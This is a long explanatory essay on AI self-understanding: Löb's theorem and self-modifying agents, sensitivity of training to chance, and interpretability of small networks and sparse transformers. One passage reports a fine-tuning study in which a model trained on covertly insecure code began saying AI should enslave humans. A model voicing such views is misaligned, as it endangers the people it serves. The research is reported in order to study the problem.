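A system that rewrites itself needs a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposes using proofs. A Gödel machine starts with one program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its goal and its own starting code, and Schmidhuber shows that this self-description need not be circular. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite. It can replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. The comparison accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later, so it won't make a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting would be better.

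Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, but he isn't worried, because in those cases "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since engineers constantly adopt improvements without a proof because they do well in tests. And the improvements a machine can't prove may include quite ordinary ones, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Take a formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic, and any statement p. It seems harmless for T to prove "if T proves p, then p is true". Löb showed that T can prove this only if it can already prove p:

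1. Assume that T proves "if T proves p, then p".
2. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then p". Arithmetic allows such sentences for much the same reason that programming languages allow quines.
3. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation. Combining this with L gives p. So if T proves L, T proves p, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
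4. Add the assumption from step 1. T can now prove "if T proves L, then p".
5. But that is L. So T has proved L, and by step 3 it can prove p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows how odd this is using the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. If a system could prove that any proof of the hypothesis would be correct, it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. When p is "0 = 1", the theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The paper also proves a version for proofs of limited length, so a machine doesn't avoid the problem just by considering only short proofs.

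In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem this creates for AI systems that modify themselves, which they called the Löbian obstacle. They wanted agents that could build successors like themselves, which could build further successors, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as an agent "tiling itself". Suppose a machine is considering a rewrite that makes its memory faster but leaves its proof system T unchanged. The new version will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is good. To approve the rewrite, the old version has to conclude that those actions will be good without knowing what they are. It needs the principle "if T proves an action is good, then it is good", which by Löb's theorem it can't prove in general.

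*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) argues that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A programmer who trusts T can see that the rewrite is fine, but the machine can't use the programmer's argument. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than doing nothing, because it can't rule out that T is inconsistent, in which case its present code might find a "proof" in favor of the best possible policy.

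Suppose we add to T an axiom that every proof in the enlarged system is correct, including proofs that use the new axiom. The enlarged system is inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of how this kind of self-trust could go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. If it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal seems safe, so it waits. Every later version does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid bringing this problem back.

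Researchers have proposed partial solutions. Fallenstein and Soares describe a ladder of systems in which each can justify trust in the one below it. A machine that starts on the seventh rung can justify only seven rewrites. They prefer an endless series in which each system can justify trust in the next, but only for claims that can be checked up to any given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t". Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the definition of an agent's belief so that Löb's proof no longer works.

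### Confidence in place of proof

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) studies reasoners that assign a probability to every mathematical statement and revise it each day. You can treat the probability as a price. If a statement has a probability of 60%, anyone can buy or sell a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this condition.

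A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it learns to get these right. Consider the statement "on day n, the reasoner gives this statement a probability below 50%". If the probability is below 50%, the statement is true and the probability should go up. Otherwise, the statement is false and the probability should go down. Over time, the probability that a logical inductor gives to such statements gets so close to 50% that the inductor can't be sure whether it is above or below 50%. The contrary program defeated any predictor that had to answer yes or no, but the same trick only leaves a logical inductor with some justified uncertainty.

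A logical inductor also trusts its future judgment. In the example from *Logical Induction* (2016), if it learns that it will later be more than 95% confident in some statement, it becomes at least 95% confident now. The theorem gives the inductor slightly imprecise knowledge of its future probabilities, because a reasoner that knew them exactly could outguess its future self on contrary statements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that fallible heuristic arguments, like the ones ARC hopes to use to explain networks, might allow self-trust too.

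So Löb's theorem is much less of a problem for systems that accept high confidence than for systems that require certainty. Still, nobody could use this logical inductor to run a self-improving AI. It wastes computing resources, it doesn't choose actions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, which may take a very long time to reach.

Engineers now rely even less on proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that look promising on benchmarks. The paper reports that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. This is a common problem with tests and has nothing to do with self-reference.

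### Fitting the weights into a context window

Even where logic allows a model to study its own weights, their number makes this difficult. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds one million tokens and each weight takes three tokens to write out, about 333,000 weights fit.

| What the model reads | Weights | Windows needed |
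|---|---|---|
| Weights into one neuron that reads Llama's residual stream | 16,384 | 0.05 |
| Chang and Lipson's network | 20,100 | 0.06 |
| One grid of 16,384 × 16,384 weights | 268 million | 805 |
| Llama's lookup table for tokens | 2.1 billion | 6,300 |
| All of Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1.2 million |

At one minute per window, reading all of Llama would take about 2.3 years, or 20 hours for a thousand copies working in parallel. So it is possible to read everything, but hard to put the pieces together. If each window were reduced to a 500-token summary, about a page, the summaries would total about 600 million tokens. Summarizing those the same way would leave about 300,000, which fits easily in one window. But each summary discards 99.95% of its input, and one fragment isn't enough to determine which details matter, because what a weight does depends on weights in other fragments.

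A model could study its own weights without reading them all into its context window. It could leave the file on disk and write software to look up weights, run the network on test inputs and measure what happens when some neurons are switched off. Human researchers don't hold all the weights in their heads either. The window limits how much the model can consider at once, but the model can still examine any part of the file.

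With those tools, a model would be in nearly the same position as its makers. An outsider could still correctly answer some odd questions that the model could not, such as "Is the model about to answer no to this question?" The model couldn't prove in general that its own proofs are correct, but Löb's theorem puts the same limit on any comparable formal system its makers use. The complexity results also apply to anyone trying to understand the network. None of this rules out a model finding the algorithm behind most of its own behavior, or changing a copy of its weights and testing whether the copy works better.

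## Experiments on how much chance decides in training

Training starts from random weights and usually uses the data in a random order. People often call training chaotic, worried that if tiny accidents decide how a network turns out, understanding it may be hopeless. Researchers can test whether training is chaotic by repeatedly training the same network with small changes, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

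### Differences that double

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor at every step. Suppose two copies of a system differ by one part in 100 million, and the difference doubles at each step. After ten steps it is still only about one part in 100,000. After 27 steps it has grown 134 million times, and the two copies no longer resemble each other.

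*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that a difference of size δ reaches full size after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps, where Λ is the average growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. When the difference doubles at each step, Λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, which again gives 27 steps. At that rate, someone who knows the starting state a thousand times more precisely can predict only ten steps further. Edward Lorenz found this kind of growth in a simple model of the atmosphere in 1963, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

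### Nudging a network during training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitive training is to small changes in a network's weights. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. Then they trained both copies on the same data in the same order, so any later difference had to come from that change. Some changes imitated one extra training step, and others added random noise. Their main network was ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained to sort tiny photographs into ten categories.

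Kwok and colleagues compared the finished copies in four ways. First, they measured the distance between the two lists of weights. Second, they measured the *loss barrier*, which is how much the loss rises along the way when one network is turned into the other by moving every weight in a straight line. If the loss stays low throughout, the two networks lie in the same valley, but if it rises in between, they lie in different ones. Third, they measured the barrier again after reordering the neurons, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Finally, they compared how the two networks' activations represented the same images.

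At the very start of training, a change only 0.01% the size of the starting weights led to a large barrier. Changing even a single weight was enough. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better way of matching neurons might lower them.

The sensitivity faded quickly, and the same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate each reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they didn't remove it.

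"Very sensitive at first" describes the results better than "chaotic", despite the paper's title. Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, though there could have been a short period of repeated doubling near the start.

Fine-tuning was usually far more stable, since it starts from weights that are no longer random. But longer original training didn't always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 1%, 10% and 100% of its original training. On two of the tasks, the fully trained version produced the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger and more recent model, also sometimes became less stable with longer training. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a model can fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this.

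In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar early period in two image classifiers. In VGG-16, a tiny change before about step 2,500 could send training into a different valley, while later changes did little. For ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500. They also tracked how training on one image would affect the network's output for others. This pattern changed a great deal early on, then kept changing only within a narrow range of directions.

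Language models may have sensitive periods much later. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At one sensitive point, a weight change of 10⁻⁵ altered 35.7% of the model's top choices for the next token within 200 steps, while the loss hardly moved. A change at step 2,000 flipped 28 of 200 answers on a test of physical common sense, but accuracy stayed at 56% because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The same change at step 4,000 flipped none. With two other seeds, the most sensitive points they found were steps 1,500 and 3,500.

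This doesn't necessarily contradict the image experiments. Many of the flipped predictions were near-ties, and two networks in the same valley can break ties differently. The effect was much smaller in a model with 1.5 billion weights, where about 2.3% of top choices changed. Liu and colleagues cut the disagreement in the small model to 0.83% by damping the training updates at the sensitive moments, but its loss ended up somewhat higher. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that learning was fastest at the learning rate where sensitivity was most widespread. Engineers may therefore have to give up some performance to make training repeatable.

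### Fractal borders

In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained small networks with many combinations of settings, such as different learning rates for different layers, and mapped which combinations made the loss fall and which made it diverge. The border between the two regions was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification he tried. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) also found fractal patterns in the effect of starting weights, in a small network trained with large steps.

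A border like this is intricate but infinitely thin, so if your settings lie off it, you can predict the outcome by knowing them precisely enough. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that predicting which solution training will reach is harder. They propose that starting points leading to different solutions are mixed together at every scale, so every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different solution.

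To test this, they measured how often two sets of starting weights a distance ε apart lead to different outcomes. In a network with four weights, this probability was proportional to ε^0.08. To halve it, you would have to specify the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely. They also trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, the exponent was zero to within 0.002, so the probability stayed almost the same as ε varied over ten orders of magnitude.

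That example used deliberately corrupted labels, and Ly and Gong distinguished outcomes by which neurons had shut down, a difference that might not affect behavior. But they report similar results with clean labels, and also when comparing what the networks computed. They present the mixing as a candidate explanation because no experiment can check every scale.

### Whether two runs learn the same algorithm

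Two networks can have very different weights and still work the same way. A popular test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a "clock" with 59 numbers and concluded that the networks had learned at least two different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The *clock* algorithm turns the two numbers into angles and adds them. The *pizza* algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. This works because pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie on the line through 2 and 8. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the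 center. One network made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza depended largely on its design. Networks that relied more heavily on attention tended toward the clock rather than the pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Others found stranger solutions, using lines or twisting curves.

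McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of the same abstract algorithm. If networks instead learned unrelated algorithms even for a task this simple, explaining one network might tell you little about the next. The shared algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the groups together single out one.

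In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied hundreds of new networks, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the first layer of neurons after attention arranged the inputs in the same disc, the shape expected of a pizza network. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

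Their account of the clock and the pizza is probably the better one, because they reexamined the original networks. It less clearly covers the solutions without circles, because their proof assumes that neurons respond in regular waves as the numbers go around. Later work, such as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), treats the circle as a robust regularity. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail has to match. For example, two people who look up a word by repeatedly halving the dictionary use the same method, even if they open it at different pages.

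### Language models trained many times

Researchers can compare the behavior and activations of language models, but not yet their whole algorithms. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs, ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar average accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Within each size, grammar and meaning were about as easy to read from one model's activations as from another's.

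The models' individual answers differed more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, 0.5 would mean giving the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak may reflect simple things that every model learns first, such as which words are common.

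Other comparisons also found a lot in common between training runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured which subjects in the training data contributed most and least at each stage. Changing only the starting weights hardly affected the pattern, while changing the order of the data may have mattered slightly more. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a model with three seeds and measured how similar its layers were to each other. The pattern of similarity was nearly identical across the three runs, with correlations above 0.99.

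Individual features are harder to match, because the tools for finding them also depend on chance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same model. About 92% of features had a match in autoencoders with 512 features, but only 55% did in those with 32,768. A feature that appears in one analysis and not another may therefore be due more to the tool than to the model.

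Chance occasionally ruins a training run. Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended up as clear outliers. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that two of four runs on noisy data diverged, although the runs differed only in their seed. With clean data, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size tested.

### The case for a science of training

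Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that training is lawful enough for a theory like those in physics, which would predict a network's overall properties without following every weight. In their view, the difficulty is complexity, since researchers already know the exact rules of training and can record every weight at every step.

They offer five kinds of evidence. Researchers can calculate exactly how some simplified networks train. They can also calculate what happens as networks become infinitely wide. They have learned to choose a good learning rate for a large network by testing small ones. Some behavior recurs across very different systems. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Finally, some measurements follow simple laws.

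One such law is that in large networks trained on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rises until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. The earlier network with one weight, which has to turn 2 into 10, shows what happens when the curvature is above that value. The slope of its loss changes by 8 for each unit change in the weight, so its curvature is 8. If the learning rate is above 2/8, or 0.25, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. At a learning rate of 0.3, for instance, the weight jumps from 3 to 7.8, which is further from the correct value of 5.

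The best-known laws are *scaling laws*, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the amount of computation used in training. The loss falls as a power of each. If the exponent for size were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%. Developers can use these laws to estimate a large model's loss from smaller models before they train it. But nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance for realistic models. The laws also describe only averages, so a developer could predict the next model's loss accurately without knowing whether the model will flatter its users.

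Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that different networks develop similar representations also has a weakness, because how similar two networks look depends on how you compare them.

They also respond to the objection that building a theory is pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. They say that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need to understand AI to oversee it. The second point is a forecast that could be wrong. Even then, the third would hold unless people were willing to let AI systems oversee themselves.

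### Unexpected lessons from fine-tuning

Training can surprise the people who run it even when its results are consistent. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of open questions on unrelated subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans.

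When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, the effect largely disappeared, even though the code was the same. The model seems to have learned from the apparent bad intent as well as the code. The effect also appeared in other models, so it wasn't an accident of one training run.

Anthropic has used this kind of carryover to improve its models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments on older versions of Claude. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test, but not its behavior in separate audits.

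Chaos doesn't explain either result. Such an experiment could give the same broad outcome across many seeds and still surprise the people running it. To predict the outcome, they would need to know how a network generalizes from its examples, and so far they mostly find that out by trying.

### Reading weights that nobody could predict

If training were chaotic, nobody could predict the final weights from approximate knowledge of the starting ones, but researchers could still read them from a file once training ended. Researchers who control every source of randomness can also repeat a run exactly and stop it at any point to inspect the network, which meteorologists can't do with a storm.

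Even if training Llama were perfectly predictable and every run produced the same 405 billion weights, it would be no easier to say what those weights do.

Sensitivity to chance in training makes it harder to apply an explanation of one network to another. Many networks trained on modular addition seem to share a general method, but a researcher still has to find which circles and neurons each one uses. For a large language model, nobody knows how much of an explanation would still hold after retraining with a new seed. An AI system that understood its own weights would face the same uncertainty about a successor trained from scratch.

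## Small networks whose workings have been worked out

Researchers learned of the clock and pizza methods by studying the weights of small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of how such a network adds. That account is still one of the most complete explanations of a trained network.

### A network that adds by rotating

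The network is a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. It does modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 50 + 80 = 17. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network's lookup table places each number on five circles. On one circle, each number sits 14/113 of a full turn past the one before. The other four circles use 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14. Adding 113 to a number makes a whole number of turns on every circle and returns to the same point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder after dividing by 113.

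On the first circle, 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, and that is where 17 lies. However, the network represents sines and cosines instead of angles, so it needs a formula from trigonometry to add them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In this example, 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine.

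The network then scores every possible answer by computing cos(x + y − z), where z is the answer's angle. This step is easy because z is fixed for each answer, so the output weights can store its sine and cosine. On each circle the right answer scores 1, but a wrong one can come very close. Eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn, so 25, which is eight more than the right answer, 17, scores 0.998 on the first circle. The other circles separate the two numbers. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

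Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible in the lookup table, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

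The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circle method had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400, which test scores had not shown. The jump came when training removed the memorized answers.

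The researchers say this work took "significant amounts of manual effort", and their measures work only for this kind of task. Later work on the clock and the pizza has questioned the explanation of how the neurons combine the two numbers, but not the existence of the circles.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies a general version of this account to other mathematical operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

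Networks trained to multiply looked much messier, because they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing them with a tool suited to addition. Numbers written as powers of the same base can be multiplied by adding their exponents. If you keep only remainders after dividing by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's frequencies become few and clean again. A network may therefore look illegible only because no one has yet thought of the right way to describe it.

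### Brain research methods on a computer chip

Researchers can easily collect true facts about a system without understanding it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

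They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped some games but not others in the remaining 385. The transistors in this last group do small general jobs, such as helping to add two bits, which one game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Another method sorted the transistors into several types by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type.

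None of this led to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording discuss a stricter standard, which is to describe a part so accurately that an artificial replacement could do its job. The formula that replaced 433 neurons in the addition network nearly meets this standard. Jonas and Kording also note that disabling transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A network trained on modular addition is about as close to that situation as a trained network gets.

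A similar test exposed a problem with the cross-layer transcoder, a newer kind of stand-in network that researchers use to trace circuits in language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy network whose logic was already known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the network's behavior but hid how the network produced it.

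### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to check an explanation is to see whether it makes something easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38.

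Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by trying all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding. Knowing the network's structure allows a shorter proof. For example, because attention produces a weighted average, the network must get the input 60, 12, 35, 20 right if it gets two simpler groups of sequences right. The sequences in both groups end in 20 and have 60 as their largest number, but one group uses only 60, 20 and 12, and the other only 60, 20 and 35. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

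Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, which used the explanation to different degrees:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rest of the explanation to treat many cases together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use rough approximations for parts of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

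The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. Each simplification ignores something small, and a proof has to cover the worst way the ignored parts could combine. In the calculation of attention, for example, the main pattern is about 620 times as large as the next one, so dropping the rest does little harm in practice. But the calculation multiplies several grids of weights. When the researchers simplified each grid separately and assumed the worst, the possible error became so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

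A weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, but among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. So far, the proofs have confirmed what the researchers already knew about their networks but have not led to any really new insight.

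### A network of 432 weights that nobody fully understands

ARC, which funded that project, now uses a standard that doesn't require proof. Under this standard, explaining why a network does well requires estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The estimate should be at least as good as one from testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks, as a challenge. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For that task, the networks read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

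The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 weights, reads lists of two numbers and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000. ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions in which the network follows a simple linear rule, checked each region, and calculated almost exactly that error rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by testing would have taken tens of thousands of lists. The next network has 32 weights, reads lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this one. With longer lists, there are far too many regions to check one by one.

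The third network has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do. One holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. After 3, 8, 5, 9, they hold about 8 and 1. Other neurons hold the largest number when one earlier number is ignored, which is useful because the result is the second largest number when the ignored number is the largest.

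Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But ARC didn't find out how the trained network does the task, because it couldn't match most of that network's neurons to those in its own design, and most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to untangle easily.

The modular-addition network has more than 500 times as many weights, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. The addition network was easier to explain partly because it used neat mathematics that people already knew. ARC's standard is also very demanding, since someone could know roughly how a network works without being able to calculate its accuracy. But the standard makes it harder to mistake a plausible story about a few neurons for a complete explanation.

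In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called the networks "uninterpreted". *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that outperforms testing on a different kind of network, by calculating how statistics such as averages change from layer to layer. But those networks had random weights, so they had learned no algorithm to explain. ARC is looking for an automatic way to make such estimates. People might not be able to follow it, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for it.

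### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections to follow.

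They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, networks with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to choose the matching closing mark.

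Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to close too few brackets after a long list, and too many if a comment before the list contained stray brackets. Both predictions were correct, and the long lists caused errors in the complete network and even in dense networks of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is right.

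Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's work to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had picked ones that looked simple. A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. They don't expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models, and they have had trouble keeping these networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

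They also tried to use a sparse network to explain a dense one, by training the two together with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network's activations, the dense network became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits. But the search for a circuit switches off parts of the network, and switching off certain parts of a large network can apparently produce behavior that the complete network doesn't have. Drori tested the search on a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was right more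 than 95% of the time. It had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also works. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full network put 81% of its probability on the right word. Drori mostly set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the failures worse. This is a criticism of the search, not of sparse training. It matters less for the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes by the full network.

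### Chosen examples and random samples

Successful case studies show that training can produce algorithms people can read, including for tasks other than arithmetic. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to goals. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so a different path can form.

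Researchers often choose to study networks and circuits that look simple, so their successes are weak evidence of how common readable algorithms are. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took random samples of nonzero weights instead. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a word like *shouted*". The researchers then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if using the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the weight's effect, and using it only where the rule did not apply restored at most 25%.

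Even in sparse networks trained to be readable, most of the sampled weights had no short rule that reliably passed the test. About 15% did in one of OpenAI's sparse networks and 10% in another sparse network, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense networks. The other weights may still be explainable, because a weight might make sense only as part of a group. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

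Gao and colleagues hope that large models contain the same kinds of circuits as small ones, but they accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Studying small networks can suggest what to look for in a large one, but researchers have to examine the large one to find out whether it is there.

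## Attempts to explain large language models from the inside

Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.7 million neurons. A researcher who spent five minutes on each, working nonstop, would need 64 years. But when researchers first looked inside language models, most of the neurons seemed to make no sense, which was a bigger obstacle than their number.

### Neurons with unrelated triggers

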